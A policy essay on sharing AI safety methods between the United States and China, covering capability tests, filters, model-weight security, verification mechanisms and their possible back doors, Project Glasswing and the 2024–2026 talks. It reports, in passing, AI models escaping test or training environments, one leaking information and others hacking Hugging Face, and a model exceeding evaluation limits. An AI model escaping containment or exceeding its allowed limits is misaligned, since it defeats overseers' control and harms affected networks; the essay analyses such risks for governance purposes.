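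Other Chinese institutions besides the Shanghai laboratory are doing this work. Also in February 2026, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presented another framework for evaluating frontier risks. The researchers work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### Shared software and joint tests

The Shanghai laboratory ran its Cybench and biology tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute that CAISI also uses. The software gives a model its tools, runs each attempt in an isolated environment, and records and scores the result. Testers can supply their own tasks, so two countries can use the same software without showing each other their most sensitive questions. American researchers created some of the laboratory's main task sets, including Cybench, and published them for anyone to use.

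This is good evidence that a Chinese institution will accept a foreign safety method. Inspect is open source, so the laboratory could check the code for itself, whereas Pakistan had feared a hidden switch in American locks. No one in Beijing had to agree to accept help from a rival, either.

Governments have mostly run joint tests with friendly countries. Bucknall and colleagues describe a joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model, and a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that used Inspect and Singapore's similar software, Project Moonshot. China was not among the network's founding members. Running joint tests with a rival is harder than sharing software, because the partner may need privileged access to the models and testing systems and could tamper with either.

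Chinese organisations do meet foreign experts in looser settings. Concordia AI held a workshop in Shanghai with FAR.AI, an American research organisation, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) thank the participants in their paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.

### Whether a procedure helps without its contents

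Knight and Singer would share how to run a test but not its tasks, findings or elicitation methods. How much this would help depends on the subject.

In computer security, a capable recipient can write its own test tasks. The Shanghai laboratory built its simulated attacks around publicly known software flaws, and it already has a working procedure. American advice on procedure would therefore leak little, but it also wouldn't help the laboratory much.

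Biology is a more promising area for advice. A laboratory study with volunteers raises difficult practical questions about safety, recruitment, fair scoring and the number of participants. The Shanghai laboratory has not reported such a study, so advice on these questions could fill a gap. Chinese biologists could then choose the experiments themselves. The leader would still have to be careful when discussing harmless substitutes, because a good substitute shares the difficult steps of the dangerous experiment, and a detailed explanation of why it is a good substitute could reveal those steps.

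Elicitation is much harder to leave out. If a tester elicits poorly, the model scores low and the tester may declare a dangerous model safe. This could be worse than having no test, because officials might rely on the result and allow wider use of the model.

The problem is greatest for open models. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a skilled, well-funded group could get it to do after modifying it. Measuring that requires the strongest elicitation methods, which a leader would be least willing to share. Most leading Chinese models are open, so withholding these methods would weaken the tests China needs most.

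The leader could still share general advice, such as giving the model many attempts and suitable tools. CAISI already publishes some of its practice. Its report on GLM-5.2 gives the computing budget for several tests and explains that the testers switched off American models' external safeguards when measuring their full capabilities.

Negative guidance could also work here. Chinese testers would describe their set-up, and Americans would say only whether it probably understated the model's abilities. But the Chinese side would have to reveal how it tests, and the Americans would hint at what better methods can achieve if they warned that the results were far too low.

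The leader could also run its secret tests on the recipient's model and report only the results. If the model's weights are open, the leader needs no one's permission to do this. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated about three weeks after the model's release. Without seeing the private questions, Z.ai could learn from the report which kinds of request its safeguards had missed, but by then it could not recall the weights.

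The tests would be most useful before release, but running them then would require the developer's cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private. Z.ai has already let outsiders test a model before release. It allowed vetted security partners to evaluate its next model, GLM-5.3, under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai cited the model's potential for harmful use, and there is no evidence that the American results influenced the decision.

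Sharing a procedure may reassure the leader even if it teaches the recipient nothing new. Sheehan argues that technical conversations often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, although they cannot guarantee that it will act.

### Safeguards outside the model

When a test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or put safeguards around it. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user. Usage limits restrict who can use the model, how much they can use it and which tools it can operate. The developer can also monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

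Filters have to be very accurate because malicious requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which ten are malicious. A filter that catches nine of the ten but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests will block about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,100 for every malicious one it catches. Knight and Singer complain that current safeguards turn away legitimate researchers in this way and still fail against sophisticated attackers. Developers can reduce false alarms by checking blocked requests more carefully or giving verified researchers wider access. They could share their experience with these measures without revealing how they built the model.

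External safeguards such as filters seem easier to share, for the same reason the first nuclear locks were. An engineer can explain where a filter fits in the system without describing the model's weights or training, and the filter does not make the model more capable. But the examples used to train a filter to recognise dangerous requests may contain dangerous knowledge. The leader would probably share the design and withhold the examples.

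The design may be the part China needs least. Chinese companies have had to screen political content for years, so they presumably know how to build filters. They may lack detailed knowledge of which biology or computer-security requests are dangerous, and the leader would want to keep that knowledge secret. Or they may have too little incentive to block such requests.

Describing a safeguard can also help people get round it. In their discussion of how to stop AI technology from spreading, Guest and Williams give the useful rule of discussing a measure only if detailed knowledge of it does not make it easier to bypass. Identity checks mostly meet this standard, because an attacker who knows about them still has to pass them. Filters meet it only if they are described in outline, because their exact rules, examples and known failures would help an attacker. If both countries used the same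 filter, a flaw in it would expose both.

Developers could instead compare how often their safeguards catch misuse and how often they raise false alarms. Bucknall and colleagues think cooperating on tests of monitoring systems is less risky than cooperating on direct tests of models.

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that none of these safeguards binds someone who has downloaded the weights. For models in the yellow zone, they recommend a restricted or staged release. For example, the developer could offer the model only through its own service while deciding whether to publish the weights. If Z.ai and its Chinese competitors followed that advice, external safeguards would protect more of their models, and for longer.

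## Security methods: protecting model weights and checking claims

A developer that relies on filters and usage limits also has to stop anyone from stealing its model's weights. The methods for protecting weights are AI's closest equivalent to the nuclear lock, because a thief can't use an encrypted model without the key, much as a thief can't use a locked bomb without the code.

### How a laboratory protects its weights

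The simplest protection is access control. A laboratory keeps the weights on as few machines as it can, limits who may read them and records every attempt to do so. This is difficult because researchers work with the weights constantly. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that some developers still store weights on researchers' laptops.

The laboratory can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the only outside connection carries one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy the whole model, and someone may notice in that time. But the connection has to stay open if the model serves customers.

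Encryption protects stored weights as long as nobody steals the key. A hardware security module is a sealed device that holds the key and uses it internally, so the key never leaves the device. Some modules erase their keys if anyone opens the case. Later American warheads had a similar safeguard, a skin that wrecked the weapon if anyone pierced it.

A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which exposes them in its memory. Encryption in use, also called confidential computing, uses chips that decrypt data only inside a protected area, so even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine should be unable to read the weights. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running.

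None of this stops an employee who has a legitimate reason to handle the weights from stealing them. A laboratory can guard against insiders by vetting its staff, watching for unusual copying and requiring two people to approve any transfer.

### RAND's five levels

RAND openly published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in 2024. The report grades security by the strongest attacker a laboratory could probably stop. Jason Matheny, who had called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI" four years earlier, co-wrote the interim version. The final report describes 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

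| Security level | Attacker the laboratory could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Later work focuses on the highest level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it and warns that AI will make weaker attackers more dangerous. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and calls for standards that keep researchers as productive as possible.

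RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the security levels from weights to the techniques that improve AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to steal those techniques. A laboratory can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. American engineers who spent months helping a Chinese laboratory secure its weights would have many conversations in which this could happen.

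### Why a leader might want a rival's laboratories to be secure

A criminal who steals a Chinese model can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. A third state that could not have built the model itself, such as North Korea, can do the same. The leader has little influence over either of them.

Good security also helps to contain the model. A model that tries to copy itself to an outside server faces the same access controls and slow connection as a human thief. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, escaped a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. If a Chinese model escaped in a similar way and took its own weights with it, it could reach American networks.

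These benefits apply only to models whose weights a company keeps private, at least for a time. They would grow if Chinese developers withheld more of their most dangerous models, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

### Why a leader might prefer them insecure

The leading country's intelligence agencies may be among the intruders that better security would keep out. Strong security at a Chinese laboratory could deprive the United States of early warning of a dangerous model or a military project. It would also hide the laboratory's techniques, including any that American companies lack.

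Helping the rival also means explaining how to defend a laboratory, and the rival is one of the attackers American laboratories most need to stop. Sharing a general principle, such as keeping few copies of the weights, reveals little, but describing which alarms a laboratory uses, how it sets them and what they miss would help an attacker. Bucknall and colleagues would therefore keep each laboratory's own measures confidential and cooperate on general standards. They point to international standards for cryptography, which countries developed together while keeping their own secure systems.

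Using RAND's security levels as a guide, the leader could share what a laboratory needs to reach SL3, which would keep out most criminals, and withhold defences against states. Its own agencies could still break into the rival's laboratories, and most of what it shared would already be ordinary commercial practice. However, North Korea might break in too. Chinese officials could also work out why the advice stopped at SL3, and they could ask China's own security industry instead.

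### Comparison with the nuclear lock

| | Early PAL | Protection of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets | A weapon that will not arm without the code | A file that nobody can read without the key |
| When the lock is open | When someone with the code prepares to use the weapon | Whenever the model runs, which may be all day |
| After a theft | The owner is missing a weapon | The owner still has the model and may not notice |
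| What the rival could gain by defeating the leader's lock | Little, since it has its own arsenal | A better model than its own |
| What the leader can no longer see | Very little, since satellites can still photograph missile sites | Possibly the inside of the laboratory |
| What the leader can safely explain | The principle of a coded switch | General principles, most of them already public |

The fourth row shows the most important difference. American officials could tell Moscow about the PAL partly because the lock was not meant to stop Soviet theft. China, by contrast, would gain a great deal from stealing the weights of a leading American model.

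Both kinds of lock may also encourage their owners to take risks. Secure storage might lead a Chinese laboratory to build a model it would otherwise have thought too dangerous to keep. It might equally make everyone safer by leading the laboratory to keep a model's weights private instead of publishing them. There is no evidence yet on which effect would be larger.

In one sense the United States has already repeated the disclosure of 1962, because anyone in Beijing can read RAND's 2024 report, just as anyone in Moscow could read McNaughton's speech. The report goes much further than the speech, listing specific attacks and grading defences against them. A Chinese laboratory with poor security in 2026 is therefore more likely to lack money, chips with the right features or motivation than the basic idea.

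### Checking a claim without seeing everything

If better security stops the leader from spying on its rival, verification that the rival agrees to could replace some of the lost information. For example, an inspector might confirm that a laboratory protects its weights properly without getting access to them, an idea that Bucknall and colleagues trace to nuclear safeguards inspections.

Suppose two governments agree that neither will let a company train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without telling the other. A company declares a training run that used 10,000 chips for 60 days. The most it can have used is:

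calculations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × time

If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and 60 days contain about 5.2 million seconds, this run could have used at most 5.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about half the agreed amount. Real chips rarely run at full speed, so the true figure would be lower. An inspector who confirms the number of chips, their type and the dates can accept the claim without seeing the model, its training data or the code.

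The calculation covers only the chips a company has declared, so a company could train part of the model in a declared data centre and the rest in an undeclared one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest adding other checks, such as spot checks on particular shipments of chips. The counting equipment would also have to resist physical tampering, and they say work on this kind of secure hardware is still at an early stage.

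Checking a specific claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation because both sides know in advance what the answer will cover. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, an inspector trying to find out what data a model was trained on may discover a valuable source nobody had mentioned, while one who asks about a single named dataset learns only whether the model was trained on it.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. Seven well-chosen questions about the size of a training run can place it in one of 128 ranges, so the parties should agree on the questions in advance. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, may also reveal more than anyone intended, including properties that even the developer did not know about.

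### Hiding a back door in the check

Two rivals have good reason to build the mechanism together, since neither would trust one the other built alone. But joint work gives each side a chance to cheat. An engineer could write the counting software to skip any calculation with a certain label. A company using that label would pass every inspection while training a much larger model than the count showed. The engineer could also make the supposedly random selection of chips for inspection predictable, so that the company knows which chips to keep within the rules.

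Pakistan feared a hidden switch that would disable its weapons. A back door in a verification mechanism would instead cause harm by giving the other side false confidence that it was safe.

Bucknall and colleagues propose open development with rewards for finding flaws, which would make both tricks riskier. An outside researcher who spotted the suspicious label could then earn more by reporting it than by keeping quiet. Each side could also compile the published code itself and check that the inspected machines run exactly that version.

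Inspecting open code doesn't reveal changes to the chip that runs it, so the parties would also need a way to check the hardware. That is difficult when the leading power wants to withhold chip designs too. A government may also pay more for a flaw than any public reward offers. Those with the best tools for finding flaws, which in 2026 were American companies, have an advantage in the search.

### Sharing the repairs and withholding the tool

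In April 2026 Anthropic began an experiment that comes close to sharing safety without capability. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and used it to find flaws for others to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first partners to receive the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

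The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The developers of both systems have fixed these flaws, and anyone can install the fixes.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Each had to meet security standards first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the new members, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States. In October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels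 of access for vetted security professionals.

Chinese organisations almost certainly had no authorised access to Mythos. Anthropic does not officially offer its Claude models in China. At an unofficial meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report.

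Even slight links to China caused trouble. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that had just joined. The company employed seven people in China, though its parent group had much larger interests there. The effort to keep the tool secret may still have failed. TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the American government put export controls on Mythos in June partly because of suspected access by a group linked to China.

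### How many flaws were fixed

Far more people can benefit from the repairs than can use the model, but the repairs have come slowly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. It knew of repairs for 629, or about 12 percent. In May the share was 6 percent (97 of 1,596), according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

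VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 repairs. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a project has released a repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

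Both counts leave out repairs that partners made to their own products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports, for example, that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. The total is therefore higher than 629, but nobody outside the project can say by how much.

The main obstacle is a shortage of people. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94 percent of the reviewed ones to be real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without that review, in some cases because the projects had asked for them. Some of the unreviewed reports were poor. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published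 reports and rated six others as minor, while nine were still pending.

### What reached China

Chinese companies run Linux servers too, so they benefit from each repair once they install it. Because the repaired code is public, they don't need to ask Washington for it or trust an American product they can't inspect. No one has measured how much safer this has made them. Publishing a repair may also endanger servers that haven't installed it, since attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

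The repairs probably leak little capability. A corrected line of code shows where the flaw was but not how the model found it. Thousands of published flaws with their repairs could help train a rival model to find more, but a Chinese developer already had plenty of examples from other sources. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the 93,450 flaws that entered the main public catalogue from January to early November 2026.

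Withholding the tool may delay rivals only briefly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Beijing company 360 Security launched a model that same month as an alternative to Mythos. The launch shows that a Chinese company was trying to catch up, though not that its model is as good.

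The repairs have not reassured Chinese officials. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August they feared the United States could use the model as a cyber weapon. Their fear is reasonable, because someone who finds a flaw can report it or exploit it. The finder also knows about the flaw for weeks or months before it is repaired, while users in China are unaware of it.

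Anthropic's ledger is a partial answer and a working example of verification. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Working out the flaw from the hash is impractical, but changing one letter of the details would change the hash. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had recorded the flaw by the time the hash appeared.

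Outsiders can't confirm from the ledger that it is complete. In November it had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic attributes the gap to the time human review takes, which is plausible given how slowly the reviews have gone. But an official in Beijing can't tell whether a missing flaw is awaiting review or being saved for an attack.

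## What has passed between the United States and China, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI at six main meetings or rounds of meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. They announced principles, further talks and a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but neither government has said it gave the other a safety method. Scientists and companies have shared much more through published papers and free software, which need no agreement between governments.

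| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No agreement | Talk |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans, not AI, will control nuclear weapons | Principle |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea | A promise to "work together" | Principle |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | The governments will hold a dialogue | Talk |
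| September 2026 | Officials in New York, then Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Talk and alerts |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans will take part in major military decisions | Principle |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts to the talks in Geneva. China sent political officials, who refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on advanced chips. *MAD problem* (The Economist, 2026) attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Chinese officials might tell it differently. If it is accurate, the Americans wanted to discuss safety separately from the chip controls, which the Chinese treated as part of the same subject. The American experts also had no technical counterparts there, so they would have struggled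 to explain a complicated safety method even if they had brought one.

That November, President Biden secured Xi Jinping's agreement that humans would keep control of nuclear weapons. The two leaders did not set out how either country would put this principle into practice or check that the other had done so.

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). His statement gave no date or agenda. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that the two sides discussed the idea in Beijing but did not formalise it.

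The dialogue began on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's report of the meeting, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade and mentions AI in only one sentence. China's commerce ministry later called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the one in Geneva.

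Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts Trump's public position with the talks his own officials were holding.

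The governments announced the results in separate statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Under both, the countries will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in or by November, and set up a channel for incidents. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement used "AI".

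The closest thing to an offer of a safety method came in a speech in New York on 10 November. Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not specify the practices, which could range from harmless ones, such as a published risk framework, to sensitive ones, such as the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention testing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

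In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its security risks. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Unlike the 2024 principle, this covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because an officer who spends a few seconds approving each target a computer suggests is in some sense involved. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

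The American government was much more specific that week about what it would withhold. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

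It is unclear whether experts held a separate meeting in November. The governments had announced no date for one by 17 November, and there was no sign of one by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China has nevertheless become more willing to talk. In Geneva, its officials reportedly would not discuss safety while the chip controls remained. In September 2026, China agreed to a regular dialogue even though the controls were still in force, and Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting days after Washington tightened them.

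The talks are also unlikely to have caused China's recent progress. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent by early October. The two governments are not known to have exchanged any technical methods in that time.

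### Warnings about AI incidents

Bessent first proposed the incident channel in New York. He later said that either government could use it to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

Incidents that might qualify had recently occurred in both countries. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation.

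If an American model escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think that the American government had attacked them. A quick warning could correct that impression and help the company remove the model by listing the machines involved and the signs of intrusion. The Americans would not have to explain how they built the model, though they would reveal that it could break into a power company.

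A warning of this kind limits the damage from one accident. If the Americans also explained how the model had escaped, they would be sharing a safety method, because Chinese laboratories could look for the same weakness in their own test environments. But an explanation might help an attacker, and nothing in the public description of the channel requires them to give one.

The governments haven't said who will staff the channel, which incidents they will report, or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

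Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed points of contact, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents would help. He thinks the two countries can set these up without first trusting each other, because they only have to recognise that both are vulnerable. Because an alert channel requires little trust, it is much easier to start than joint work on a complicated method.

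Earlier channels have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Governments may also hesitate to send a warning, since doing so would mean admitting that a leading company has lost control of its model. The company will usually know about the problem first, but Lim and Kok point out that the plan so far does not involve the private sector.

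Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before the two negotiate what each must disclose. At the same October event, Matt Sheehan named more technical subjects, including how to build a test environment that a model can't escape and how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested. If the official dialogue took these up, it would begin to cover safety methods.

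### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary domestic agreement, not a treaty with China, and in it the companies promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards among the subjects the accord covers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the terms leave the companies to police themselves.

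The accord has no Chinese signatory, and none of its reported terms concerns sharing methods with a rival. If the audits work well, though, American officials could describe a tested practice to China in the exchange that Bessent expects. The accord gives Beijing little other reassurance because it sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models. In Gan's model, it therefore does not slow the race.

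### Published papers and free software

Chinese developers can already get many American safety methods from public sources, without waiting for the dialogue. OpenAI published how it trained InstructGPT from human feedback, Anthropic its method for teaching Claude the reasons behind good behaviour, and RAND its security levels for model weights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also runs some of its tests on Inspect, Britain's free testing software.

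Researchers from the two countries also write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues reported in April 2025 that China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017. Most of those papers have no foreign co-author, however, so the exchange is fairly small. The finding also predates the disputes of 2026, which may have made some researchers more cautious.

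Co-authors can pass on tacit knowledge, but usually between universities, and the unpublished methods that would be most useful to a Chinese developer are more often inside companies. Participants in unofficial talks between the two countries told The Economist that the technical experts needed for real progress are often missing.

The *International AI Safety Report*, first published in January 2025, gives both governments a common account of the evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and the United States and China were among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises published research, so it gives readers little they could not find elsewhere. It helps mainly by getting experts from rival countries to agree on what the research shows.

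Karson Elmgren, who wrote the RAND commentary, thinks that for some purposes it could be enough for officials in both countries to read the same technical papers. He told The Economist that they may then each respond sensibly without coordinating. This is the least demanding form of sharing, because neither side has to reveal anything new or trust the other. However, neither learns whether the other has acted on what it read.

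Free software can spread capabilities as easily as safety methods. *MAD problem* cites Baidu and other large Chinese laboratories, which use open-source code from Anthropic that governs how AI agents communicate. Anthropic made this code available to everyone while American officials were debating whether it was safe to discuss testing with China. Common rules may make agents more predictable, but they also help developers build more useful ones.

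American companies can also benefit from Chinese AI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's escaped agents. The models' safeguards, which American analysts want to share with China, blocked the requests, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models, and a single case can't show that they make the world safer.

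### How much is left to share

Open publication has made it largely unnecessary for governments to share the basic ideas behind today's safety methods with China. Chinese engineers already understand RLHF and the encryption of model weights.

Material that is still unpublished includes the private tasks in dangerous-capability tests, the strongest elicitation methods, the examples used to train filters and the details of each laboratory's security. Some of this is among the most dangerous material to share. Official sharing could probably add the most by passing on practical experience of running a large human study or a reliable test environment, which is less sensitive and which papers convey poorly.

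Companies have become more secretive about how they build their models. A year after describing InstructGPT's training in detail, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data and training details out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Companies still withhold such details for most leading American models.

It is harder to tell whether companies publish less about safety. Anthropic's 2026 paper on training Claude includes several full prompts, which is more detail than a competitor could have expected. But one paper does not establish a trend, and outsiders can't count what companies decide not to publish. Still, OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 and Anthropic's openness about alignment together resemble the policy proposed for governments. The companies adopted these practices for their own reasons, and they could as easily stop publishing safety work if it began to reveal too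 much about their models.

That would make an official channel more valuable. Safety methods for agents are now closely tied to how developers train the agents, so a company may struggle to explain its safety training without describing the rest of the training. A government that wanted to share such a method with China might need to negotiate with the company before negotiating with Beijing.

Publishing a method also doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. The Economist reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with documents that omitted safeguards common at American laboratories. The magazine suggests that Chinese laboratories may lack the time or money for more testing, or may think their models are not yet powerful enough to need it.

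### What each side suspects

One of Chinese critics' two main fears about safety talks is that the United States will use safety as a reason to hold China back. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a country that has better technology. He traces part of this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. An agreement that fixed China in second place would remind them of those treaties.

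The other fear is that Americans will use the talks to learn China's secrets. Some American supporters of dialogue give grounds for this fear. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks show the United States where China is going and what has succeeded or failed. She added that a country that shuts itself out cannot understand the other's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to send diplomats rather than engineers to the next meeting.

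One-way sharing would avoid the second problem. If the United States explained a method, as it did with nuclear locks, Chinese engineers could listen without revealing anything about their own models. In the dialogue Bessent describes, each side would disclose something. This is fairer and easier for American politicians to defend, but it makes Chinese suspicion harder to overcome. *MAD problem* describes a compromise in which the countries agree on how to test models but each keeps its results private, which could ease fears of leaking technical data.

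China also rejects the division between safety and capability on which the proposal depends. Under its plan for international AI governance, Western countries would share AI technology with poorer ones. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan probably meant American chip controls, but the objection would apply equally to a country that shared its safety methods and withheld everything else.

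Americans doubt that China is sincere. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China expresses concern about AI safety to make the United States look bad. American diplomats recall that China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. A safety dialogue that China can suspend over an unrelated dispute would be unreliable in an AI emergency.

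On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless" and, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to create a monopoly.

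The dispute makes any technical help to these companies politically difficult in Washington, even though they build the models that most need protection. But if the accusation is true, the companies already obtain capability from American products that anyone can pay to use, and discussing how to run a safety test might give them little more.

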